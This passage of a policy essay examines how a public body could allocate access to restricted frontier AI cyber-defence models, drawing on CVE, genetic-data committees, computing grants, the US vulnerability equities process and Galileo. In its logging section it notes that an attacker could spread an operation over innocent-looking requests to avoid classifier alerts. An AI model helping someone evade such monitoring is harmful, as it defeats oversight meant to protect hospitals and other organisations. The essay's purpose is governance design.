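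It is less clear who controls the CVE programme as a whole. Help Net Security's *CISA looks to partners to shore up the future of the* (2025) reports that a board makes the decisions and MITRE administers them. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes the board as largely advisory and gives MITRE the final say. CISA wrote in *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* that leadership of the programme belongs to CISA.

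This mattered little until April 2025, when MITRE warned that its government contract was about to run out. The programme seemed likely to close for roughly a day, until CISA extended the contract by 11 months. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million, but nobody has published the programme's annual budget. CISA's *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* blamed contract administration and denied any funding problem, which is hard to reconcile with a MITRE vice president's comment that CISA had "identified incremental funding". Whatever the cause, the programme had one funder and no reserves, so a delay in one department's paperwork could have stopped a service used worldwide.

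Some board members had been preparing an alternative, the CVE Foundation, since August 2024, and announced it after the scare. They argued that a single government shouldn't sponsor a programme that companies and countries everywhere rely on. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) reports CISA's reply that privatising the programme would reduce its value as a public good, because software companies have their own interests in how flaws are recorded. Both objections have force, and Leiserson and colleagues propose a way to meet them. Governments, charities and industry would jointly fund and govern a global catalogue of numbers, and each country or region would build its own services on top.

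In January 2026 the board learned that the money would not run out in March. According to CSO's sources, CISA had moved the programme from leftover funds to a protected line in its budget. This made the programme's funding more secure, but the programme did not become more accountable, as MITRE refused to show the new contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. Officials warned in August that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that in early November the Senate had still not begun to debate its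 version of the bill.

ENISA now runs a European vulnerability database. It uses CVE numbers, so defenders do not have to translate between two systems, but Europe still depends on the American contract. Some Europeans reportedly want to amend EU law so that it refers to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number.

AI has made the programme's workload much heavier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in April one analyst expected 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. By mid-September the programme had already published more than 67,000, and the forecast for the year had risen to 96,000. Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, said in August that she didn't think the programme could keep up. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), the analyst Jerry Gamblin argues that a rising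 count isn't a catastrophe, because CVE only names flaws and people are getting better at finding them. He is right that a longer catalogue doesn't make software less secure, but someone still has to check each report. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli says in Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) that incorrect reports have become more convincing.

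OpenAI could already number flaws in its own products in 2025. In 2026 the programme gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number flaws that their models find in some other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months:

- A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce.
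- The company may not number a flaw in a product whose maker is itself a numbering authority.
- Any other maker may choose who issues the number. If nobody has done so after 72 hours, the AI company can.
- The company must warn the maker before going public and should propose a fix where feasible.

A public programme has set conditions that both companies accept, and can end the arrangement after reviewing it. It could do this because the companies wanted something it controlled. A body that wants to allocate Mythos accounts, by contrast, needs access to a model that Anthropic controls.

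A more basic difference between CVE and AI access is that any number of people can use the same CVE number at no extra cost, and the number alone doesn't let anyone break into a system. The programme therefore doesn't need to vet readers, so its record is weak evidence of how well a public body would do such vetting.

### Committees that release genetic data

Genetic data resembles a restricted model more closely, because researchers need it and a careless or dishonest user can harm other people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps data from many studies in an archive called dbGaP. Volunteers gave their DNA for particular purposes, such as diabetes research, and a data access committee checks whether each proposed use fits what they agreed to.

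To apply for the data, a hospital scientist describes the project and the data it needs. A hospital official co-signs, which makes the hospital responsible too. The committee, made up of government staff, checks only whether the applicant qualifies and the use is permitted, and doesn't judge the quality of the research. Approved users promise not to try to identify anyone, and must report on their work and renew their approval every year. The NIH pays for the archive and the review, while researchers pay for their own computers.

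The best early evidence comes from a committee that controlled access to data from six genetic studies. In *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (2013), Ramos and colleagues counted 945 requests up to 2011, of which the committee approved 749, or 79%. The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to eight in 2011. They also found eight breaches of the rules, most of them procedural. None exposed a participant's identity or private data.

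That is an encouraging result, though some authors were involved in running the system, and a committee learns only of breaches that someone detects. The requests also concerned just six studies with fairly similar rules. Consistency is harder across a larger system. The European Genome-phenome Archive stores data from many institutions but lets each one name its own committee, so an applicant who wants to combine data from ten hospitals may face ten sets of forms and ten waits.

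The NIH has also changed its mind about what needs protection. It once published summary statistics from genetic studies openly, assuming that nobody could identify an individual from them. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was in the group studied. The NIH moved the summaries behind controlled access within days. Ten years later it reopened most of them, judging that the risk was low and the benefit to research considerable. Officials could likewise relax a limit on an AI capability once attackers can get that capability elsewhere.

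In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in six countries, including China and Russia, from its controlled data. Researchers elsewhere kept their access because the NIH knew which institution was responsible for each account. In June 2026 Anthropic lacked that information about its customers, so it had to switch off two models for everyone.

Access to genetic data differs from access to Mythos in what the user receives. A researcher who downloads genetic data has a copy that the NIH can't take back, so the committee must get its decision right at the start. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. A Mythos user has only an account, which the developer can close. But the committee can check a project against a consent form, while no document defines the proper uses of a hacking tool.

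### Grants of public computing time

Universities have shared supercomputers for decades by having other scientists review requests for time. Applicants explain what they want to find out, why they need such a large machine and whether their software will run well on it. Requests to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have long exceeded the hours available, so allocators often cut the hours of projects that reviewers have recommended. Researchers competing for time through INCITE, the Department of Energy's main programme for its largest machines, usually apply by June and wait until January to start work.

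The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) extends this system to AI. A government task force proposed it in January 2023 because academic researchers could not afford the computers that AI companies had. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot began a year later without that money. The NSF led it, ten other federal agencies took part, and companies and nonprofits donated much of what it offered.

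The pilot opened in January 2024 and announced its first 35 projects in early May, including work on language model safety and medical images. Several hundred projects have followed. Only researchers and teachers based in the United States could apply, and most came from universities. The hospital that wants to scan its patient records system would have had little chance of getting access, because scanning old code for known kinds of mistakes isn't new research, even if it protects many patients.

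The donations are the most instructive part for AI access. NVIDIA offered computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. Public reviewers chose which applicants received these resources, but the donors had often already set the amount and purpose. A public body that depends on donated model access can allocate it fairly, but the company can still reduce the supply.

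Computing time also differs from a dangerous capability in who is harmed when it goes to the wrong applicant. A weak project that gets 10,000 hours wastes them and leaves a stronger project without, whereas a dishonest user who gets a model that writes exploits may cause an uninvolved organization, such as a hospital, to lose its records. Peer reviewers know how to rank scientific ideas, but they have little experience judging whether an applicant can keep its passwords safe. A committee can also cut an applicant's token budget by half, but it can't divide access to an exploit in the same way.

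### Agencies that choose between revealing a flaw and using it

When the National Security Agency (NSA) finds a zero-day vulnerability, it can tell the software's maker, so that everyone gets a patch, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. American agencies settle such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, State and the CIA, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The main steps are:

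1. The agency that holds the flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If one objects, it has seven working days to seek agreement with the agency that submitted the flaw.
4. If they fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. It also considers the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, and the damage to American companies and alliances if the secret comes out. At least once a year, agencies reconsider each flaw they keep secret. The charter favours disclosure in most cases but allows exceptions, such as when a company sells the government a flaw on condition that it stays secret.

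An earlier case shows the harm that can follow when an agency keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA reportedly spent more than five years using EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and in May criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts and identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. The infected hospitals share the blame because they had not installed the patch or protected themselves in other ways, but they would have had years longer to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

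The strongest argument for keeping some flaws secret is that rivals may never find them. In the 2017 RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. If that rate still held, an agency that disclosed a flaw would usually lose a useful secret while taking nothing from its opponents. The rate probably no longer holds, because several companies' models are now searching the same popular programs. As those models improve, someone else's scan becomes more likely to find a flaw that a government is hiding.

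Outsiders can't judge how well the agencies balance disclosing flaws against keeping them. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to an official report, including ten that agencies had first considered in earlier years. The public version of the report didn't give the number of flaws the agencies kept, so the 39 could be nearly all of the total or a small part of it.

Officials also use the process to decide what the government should do with one flaw it has kept secret, whereas access to an AI model lets many people find flaws in bulk. OpenAI's agents returned 2,308 suspected Linux flaws within 12 hours, about 60 times the number of flaws the US government disclosed in all of 2023. A board that meets monthly could set rules for such findings, but it couldn't debate them individually. The conflict of interest is more directly relevant, because any intelligence agency that approved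 hospitals' scans or stored their results would face it too.

### Why Europe built a second GPS

The US military built the Global Positioning System and lets anyone in the world use its civilian signal without applying or paying. Until May 2000, it deliberately limited that signal's accuracy to about 100 metres and gave its own forces a more accurate one. The US can also jam the civilian signal in a war zone. European airlines, ports and telephone networks came to depend on a service their governments had no vote over.

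The European Commission proposed a system separate from GPS, Galileo, in 1999. The United States objected that Europe had no need to duplicate a free service, and that signals on similar frequencies could make it harder to jam an enemy without jamming American forces too. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and keep their military signals separate. A receiver can now use both systems together, which makes it more accurate and reliable.

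Europe paid heavily for this independence. Private companies were supposed to cover two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo, but that plan collapsed in 2007 because they would not accept the risk, and the EU then paid the full cost. Its budget for Galileo and a smaller companion system was about €3.4 billion for 2007–2013 and €7 billion for 2014–2020. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the proposal.

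Whether Galileo was worth the money depends on how much one values protection against a danger that never materialized. The US stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal before Europe had committed most of the money, and it has never cut its allies off from GPS altogether. But a state with a working alternative does not have to rely on another state's goodwill. Each system can also back up the other. In July 2019 a ground fault took down Galileo's services for almost a week, and most users hardly noticed because their receivers continued with GPS.

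Galileo has an encrypted service for governments, and its rules offer a useful model for vetting. EU law sets common security standards, but each member state decides which of its own police forces, emergency services or other bodies may use the service, and names an authority to supervise them.

However, a jointly owned institution can still exclude one of its members, just as a single government can. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, but it lost its place in the secure part of the programme after voting to leave the EU. The government then spent money studying a British system, which would have cost an estimated £3 to 5 billion to build, and gave up the idea in 2020.

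Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier AI as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, even from allies. The same fear led Europe to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. But a navigation satellite does the same job for more than a decade, while a frontier model can fall behind within months. A European model that took 17 years to arrive, as Galileo did, would be useless. Ordinary users also don't need anyone's approval to use a navigation signal, because serving one more driver costs nothing and endangers nobody. For AI, the affordable equivalent of a second satellite network is a weaker model run on public computers.

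### Lessons that more than one case supports

**Who can stop the service matters more than who owns it on paper.** CVE had a board, hundreds of contributors and users in every country, but losing one contract could have closed it. NAIRR's reviewers were independent, but they could only allocate what donors gave them. Having several funders would have helped CVE in 2025, but it would not help if a supplier withdrew. Europe needed a second system to protect against that. An institution that allocates AI access could lose its funding or its supplier, and money would not protect it if the supplier withdrew.

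Approval can be quick when reviewers only check whether an applicant meets fixed conditions. The genetic data committee worked this way and typically answered in eight days, while computing programmes compare rival projects and take months. Fixed conditions suit a capability that many organisations could use at the same time. Ranking applicants makes sense only where something is scarce, such as free credits or a developer's spare computing power.

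Large systems also work better when a central office doesn't judge every case. CVE's numbering authorities, the officials who co-sign requests for genetic data and Galileo's national authorities all know their own users or products better than a central office would. However, delegating decisions leads to uneven treatment, as applicants to several European genetic data committees find. Common standards reduce this unevenness, but someone has to enforce them, and CVE still has problems with incomplete records from its many contributors.

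The body that allocates access should not have a strong interest in using what it allocates. The NSA has this conflict because it provides the secretariat for the vulnerability process, which can take away the agency's own spying tools. Software makers who number flaws in their own products have a milder conflict, because a public record can embarrass them. These conflicts don't prove that anyone cheated, but they make secrecy more damaging, because outsiders can't rule out cheating without figures on both refusals and approvals. The genetic data committee's study reported both figures, as well as breaches. The vulnerability process publishes only one of the two, and the CVE board cannot read the contract its programme depends on.

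Shared-access institutions should set rules for excluding users before anyone wants to exclude one. Britain learned what access it would lose by leaving the EU only after it had helped pay for the Galileo satellite system, and a policy change ended access to NIH data for researchers in six countries. Governments will sometimes have good reasons to cut a user off, but users who already know the possible grounds and the notice period can at least arrange a fallback, as Europe did with satellite navigation.

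## How would a shared access regime work?

In a shared access regime, a body other than the developer sets the rules on who may use a restricted model and applies them to each applicant. No such regime exists yet for Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, but several proposals describe parts of one.

### The proposals so far

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else. Policy researchers have set out three versions. Under "promote access", a developer opens a fairly low-risk tool to everyone and encourages weak defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer checks users and controls which functions each group gets. Under "deny by default", only a handful of closely watched users get the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic began near "deny by default" in April, with about 50 chosen organisations, and its October tiers are closer to "manage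 access".

The choice depends on how dangerous the model is, how many people rely on the defender, and how safely the defender could use the tool. Patients rely heavily on a hospital, but it may have no security team to check its patient records and infusion pumps, so a specialist firm might run the model for it. In the strictest version, a government could keep the model to itself, attack other organisations' systems with their permission, and tell them what it found. The researchers wrote this framework for developers. A public body could use it too, but the framework doesn't settle who should choose.

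In April, Anthropic suggested an independent public-private body, which could either approve users or only coordinate repairs. The company didn't specify who would appoint the members or whether Anthropic would have to follow their decisions. In October, it expanded its own application system instead.

OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said in April that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", as Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from 21 October, calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. It also calls for governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. A government could adopt all of these measures and still leave OpenAI to choose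 Daybreak's customers.

Under the US executive order of June 2026, the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get new models first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that this status has no public criteria. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for which models the process covers and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models independently. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, so a power company in Portugal, for example, would have no say in the rules, although they would be clearer.

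Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without a frontier developer pool capability within their region and negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee has to name the models it covers, or a supplier could meet it by providing last year's models. It also needs the agreement of both the supplier and the US government.

Australia's cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in the country, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). A training site could give Australia bargaining power, but the country would have a right to use the models only if the contract included one.

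### Getting the model from its developer

A public body can't promise the hospital anything until it has secured a model. It has four main ways to do so:

| Route | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer promises access | The developer changes its mind, or its government holds it back |
| Purchase | The body buys capacity for many users | The supplier raises the price once users depend on it |
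| Licence condition | The developer must serve approved defenders if it wants to sell in the country | The developer stays out of a small market |
| Compulsion | A law or emergency order forces the developer to supply the model | The developer sues, or is beyond the government's reach |

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements, and in September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until after an American review. A licence condition has more force, but it binds only companies that want to sell. In April, Anthropic arguably avoided European obligations by not putting Mythos on the market.

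Forcing a company to provide access is harder than forcing it to shut a model off. In June, the US government needed only a letter to make Anthropic switch off two models. To make a company serve 10,000 hospitals, the government would also need the company's servers, its engineers and regular updates to its safeguards, and a company that is fighting the order in court has little reason to provide them well.

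For most countries, buying from more than one supplier looks like the most practical start. NATO's communications agency already uses OpenAI's security models. Its director general, Dylan Browne, says the agency will study how many tokens it uses to compare competing products and make procurement decisions, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Buyers may also have a third American supplier. Google's Fairwind Program, announced in September in Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), gives governments and trusted partners limited access to its cyber defence tools. Competition would help with the price, but an order from Washington could stop all three suppliers at once. The buyer therefore also needs a published model on its own computers, even if that model is weaker.

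### Deciding who qualifies

A list of eligible sectors is the easiest rule to apply. The hospital would qualify, but a two-person company whose code runs inside thousands of infusion pumps might not. The Federation of American Scientists recommends criteria based on function, which would include that company but require more judgement from officials and give applicants less certainty. A threshold based on reach, like the 100 million people Anthropic had in mind in June, would exclude the hospital. A workable rule might combine a published list of sectors with a route for anyone who can show that essential services rely on their software.

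Someone then has to confirm that the applicant is genuine and can handle the tool. A health regulator already knows the hospitals it oversees, but thirty regulators may each apply a different standard. Private assessors might work faster, but they have a reason to approve applicants if the applicants pay them. Federally funded research centres could audit the assessors, since the centres don't depend on developers' money. But the centres do depend on government contracts, so they may be reluctant to criticise the agency that hired them.

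Slow vetting can also do harm. Anthropic now plans to publish critical flaws as soon as 30 days after reporting them, so a hospital that waits six weeks for access could first hear of such a flaw when attackers do. The body could set itself a deadline of ten working days, after which applicants still waiting for an answer would get a scan that returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. An impostor who got this scan would not be able to direct the model, but the body would still have to check that applicants owned the code they submitted.

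An organisation under attack can't wait ten days. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion article by two Yale law students, describes an October attack on OpenCode, which makes a coding tool. Frontier models helped OpenCode at first, until their safety filters blocked further help. OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's access programme, and OpenAI happened to accept it during the attack.

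The students want the US government to run an emergency line that gives victims about 72 hours of monitored access without the usual safeguards. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, could verify many callers quickly because nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service.

Attackers would call the line too. The law against lying to a federal agency, which the students expect to deter them, would hardly deter a spy in another country. CISA has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022. It might make better use of its records by offering emergency access with each warning, using contact details it already has. An impostor would then find it much harder to start the process.

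### Sharing out limited capacity

Approved users may still have to queue, because computing power, free credits and reviewers' time are all limited. The obvious ways to order the queue have different faults:

- First come, first served favours organisations with staff to fill in forms.
- Selling to the highest bidder favours banks over hospitals.
- Ranking applicants by the harm a scan might prevent takes time and invites lobbying.
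- A lottery is quick and hard to influence, but it gives a city's water company the same chance as a village library.

OpenAI's stated priorities are reasonable, but they can compete when capacity is short. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists both companies whose work protects thousands or millions of users and small operators such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Running a scan for a cloud provider may leave too little capacity to run one for a school.

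The body can avoid some of this conflict by allocating scans to programs instead of organisations. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same patient records system, and one scan costs $1,875 (the cost example below explains this figure). If every hospital scans the system, they spend $375,000 in total and mostly find the same flaws. The supplier could instead scan it once for $1,875 and fix the code. The hospitals would then need scans only for software they wrote themselves and for mistakes in setting up software they bought.

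The body could also make each organisation's next scan depend on its progress with repairs, to avoid paying for scans that nobody acts on. It should count only flaws that the organisation can fix. Otherwise, the hospital could lose its next scan because a pump manufacturer was slow to fix a flaw.

### Hosting the model and keeping records

If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off everyone's access, but a body that holds the weights itself has to keep them secure.

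A hospital without security staff might be better off with a security company's product. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how the company is bringing its models into partners' products and services. The hospital would then depend on two companies, and the partner might know about all its customers' unpatched flaws. A government agency could instead scan hospitals itself and give them the results. Few people would have access to the model, but the agency would learn the weaknesses of every hospital it scanned, and the size of its staff would limit how many it could scan.

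Whoever runs the model needs some record of its use, or a dishonest technician at one hospital could use it to attack another unnoticed. But a full record contains the unpatched flaws of the technician's own hospital and perhaps patient data. If the developer keeps the full record, it can investigate quickly, but a thief or a foreign court may obtain the data. If only the hospital keeps the record, a dishonest insider may be able to erase it.

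The body could split the record of requests in two. The developer would run its classifiers on each request as it arrived and keep only the time, the account and any alerts. The full log would go into encrypted storage that could be opened only after an alert, and only if the public body and an independent officer both agreed. The hospital could have the log deleted a fixed time after it installed the patches. A patient attacker might still spread an operation over many innocent-looking requests that never raise an alert, so the officer should also open a small random sample of logs.

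### Passing on what users find

When the hospital finds a flaw in its infusion pumps, it should tell the manufacturer first. The body has to decide how long the manufacturer has to fix the flaw before it becomes public. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that in November Anthropic cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others. Project Zero, Google's team that searches for security flaws, will cut its window from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Both say that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during that window.

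Short deadlines put pressure on people who are already behind. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that Patch the Planet, through which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source maintainers, had 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October. It had written patches for 679 of those findings, and maintainers had accepted 466.

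Accepted patches can also cause new problems. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that maintainers had merged and found 21 regressions, where a change broke or slowed something that had worked before. The firm says none of them broke a security protection. It had a reason to be lenient because it was checking its own work, but it was frank enough to publish a high number of regressions.

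A body that published flaws after 30 days without paying for repairs would often tell attackers about flaws that nobody had fixed. Without a deadline, a careless manufacturer could leave hospitals exposed indefinitely. The body could start with a 30-day deadline and extend it when the manufacturer shows progress and nobody appears to be exploiting the flaw.

If twenty hospitals find the same flaw in a pump model, a clearinghouse can merge their findings into the one report the manufacturer needs. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the US government's promises about its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, were overblown, though they expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

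A clearinghouse can make its central list less useful to thieves by passing exploits straight to the manufacturer and keeping only what it needs to recognise duplicates, such as the product and the part of the code affected. A thief who stole the list would still learn where to look for the flaws.

### Intelligence agencies and unpatched flaws

An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks loses a tool whenever a manufacturer fixes a flaw the agency was using, so it may ask the body to show it new findings early or to delay a report. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the process American agencies use to keep some flaws for offensive operations. A shared access regime also raises the question of whether that process should ever apply to flaws that hospitals found while defending themselves.

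A good practical reason to exclude intelligence agencies is that a hospital may stop reporting its findings if it suspects spies will use them, and a foreign hospital may never apply. The simplest safeguard is to send every finding to the manufacturer automatically within, say, 24 hours, with no way for an official to intervene. Intelligence agencies would lose little, because they can search for flaws with their own models. They could still advise the body on current threats without seeing individual findings.

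An agency might have a better case for delay if it were watching a foreign power use the flaw and a patch would reveal the surveillance. The law could let a judge approve a delay of a few days. Such exceptions tend to grow, so the body should publish how often judges grant them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a useful principle for records of important AI decisions: secrecy may cover a record's content but never its existence. The public would then learn, for example, that judges had delayed four reports in a year, but not which ones.

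### Refusals, appeals and suspensions

If the body turns the hospital down, it should give its reasons in writing within days. If the only problem is a missing document, it should ask for the document. The hospital also needs someone to appeal to. A second official in the same body could answer quickly but might be reluctant to overrule a colleague. A court would be more independent but could take so long that a newer model had replaced the one in dispute.

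An independent panel with a two-week limit would be a reasonable compromise. When the reasons are classified, a lawyer with security clearance could see them and argue the hospital's case. This is still worse than an ordinary appeal, because the hospital can't correct mistakes in reasons it can't see.

If the hospital's account starts attacking a stranger's network, the developer should suspend it within minutes, without asking permission. The public body would then have perhaps 72 hours to decide whether to restore the account. If the developer made that decision too, it could overrule the body's approvals by suspending the users the body had approved. A policy change that excludes a whole country or sector is less urgent, so users should normally get months of notice and help moving to another model.

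Rosenbacke and colleagues ask anyone who claims to control an AI system for four things: an identifiable person responsible for the decision, a date from which the arrangement applies, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. The body could meet this standard by naming the official responsible for suspensions, giving the date that official's powers began, publishing how many refusals it reversed on appeal, and letting outsiders watch a yearly test of the suspension system.

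### A cost example

Suppose that one scan uses 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. These counts are illustrative, and a large program could need far more. At Anthropic's April prices for Mythos Preview ($25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens), the scan would cost:

50 × $25 + 5 × $125 = $1,875

Four scans a year for 10,000 organisations would cost $75 million, close to the whole budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. If the price halved, the total would fall to $37.5 million, and if each scan needed four times as many tokens at the April price, it would rise to $300 million. Discounts for text that the model rereads could reduce the cost.

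The next table adds staff and repair costs to the cost of the model, again with illustrative figures. The figures are based on three working days a year to check and supervise each organisation, and two flaws per scan that take two days each to fix.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 40,000 at $1,875 | $75 million |
| Staff to approve and supervise users | 135 people at $150,000 | $20 million |
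| Repairs | 80,000 flaws, two days each at $600 a day | $96 million |
| Total | | $191 million |

On these assumptions, the programme costs about $19,000 a year for each organisation, and half of that pays for repairs. If each flaw took four days to fix instead of two, repairs would cost more than twice as much as the scans. A government that funds only access would leave hospitals to pay for repairs themselves.

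The 40,000 scans would use 2.2 trillion tokens a year, which is not unusual for a large institution. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. At that rate, NATO would use 2.2 trillion tokens in a little over seven months.

Taxes could fund the body without making it depend on the companies it deals with, but a new government might cut its budget. User fees would discourage the poorest hospitals, which may need the most help. A levy on developers would make the companies that profit from these models contribute, but if the levy rose with their sales, the body might hesitate to restrict a popular product.

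Donated credits are quick to arrange, but the donor controls the supply. If it were cash, the $1 billion that OpenAI has committed to subsidised access, training and support would pay for the scans in this example for 13 years.

### Three kinds of institution

A national agency, a public-private body or a pooled international body could run the regime:

| | National agency | Public-private body | Pooled international body |
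|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the hospital's application | Government officials | A board or staff answerable to both sectors | Member countries, under common rules |
| Main advantage | Clear legal powers and one government to hold responsible | Technical knowledge | Shared costs and more bargaining power |
| Main danger | Political favouritism and pressure from intelligence agencies | Capture by companies that sell or want the tools | Delay and disputes between members |

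**A national agency** can act quickly on systems that its own government runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier AI in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, all since patched. A central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These results are encouraging, but the officials had the authority to get the government's own systems fixed, which they would not have over a private clinic's software.

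American experience shows why an agency needs published criteria. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report, attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter and adds that a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Without public rules or a list of decisions, an excluded company could not tell whether officials had judged it unsafe, preferred a competitor or played no part.

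**A public-private body** would know more about the technology, because some of its members would build or use it. But those members' companies could also capture the body. A developer on the board might favour its own customers, and a large security firm might support requirements that its smaller competitors can't afford. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may give way to it without any pressure.

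The body could let developers explain what their models can do but give them no vote on the criteria or on applicants. Hospitals, open-source maintainers and patients' groups could hold some seats instead. The body could also bar its senior staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave. Rules this strict would put off some of the experts the body most needs, so it would have to pay them well.

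**A pooled international body** could negotiate for many countries too small to get good terms alone. NATO and the EU have taken a first step toward this. OpenAI writes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and that all four have fixes. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team also reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws from that review and confirmed 95% as genuine.

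These results cover only findings that maintainers had assessed, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing its customers favorably. They do show that an international body can use restricted models well, but not that it can judge outside applicants. ENISA and NATO received access for their own work, and OpenAI made the decision to grant it.

Delay would be the biggest problem. If twenty governments had to agree before the body could adopt a new model, a newer one might appear before they finished. Majority voting would be faster, though an outvoted country might leave. The members could agree on common security standards and let each country approve its own users, as with Galileo's secure service.

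The three forms can also be combined. An international body could buy capacity in bulk, national agencies could approve hospitals in their own countries, and a mixed panel could advise both on what the models can do. Each extra body adds a place where an application can be delayed, so each hospital should deal with only one of them.

### Why would a developer agree?

Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some control over their customers, and the public might still blame them if an approved user attacked someone. In return, a public body could take over thousands of checks on water companies and hospitals that the developers know little about. It could also bring in users who can't afford the tools on their own. A government that had helped write the rules might be less likely to order a sudden shutdown, though an agreement with a foreign agency would not bind the US government.

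OpenAI has another reason to want quick access for defenders. Baker argues in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that criminals don't need the most advanced models, because mid-tier ones already help them considerably. If she is right, a long wait for vetting hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers. A public body that promised quick decisions would therefore be more attractive to OpenAI than one that only promised stricter checks.

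Developers would probably insist on keeping the model weights and the power to suspend accounts immediately. They would also want protection from lawsuits over the actions of users the public body had approved. That protection could make them less careful about monitoring, so it should lapse if a developer ignores an alert or switches off an agreed safeguard.

If a developer still refused, the body could buy from a competitor, and a large market such as the EU could make supply a condition of doing business there. A small country acting alone would have little leverage if every supplier refused, and would have to use a published model while it looked for partners to negotiate with.
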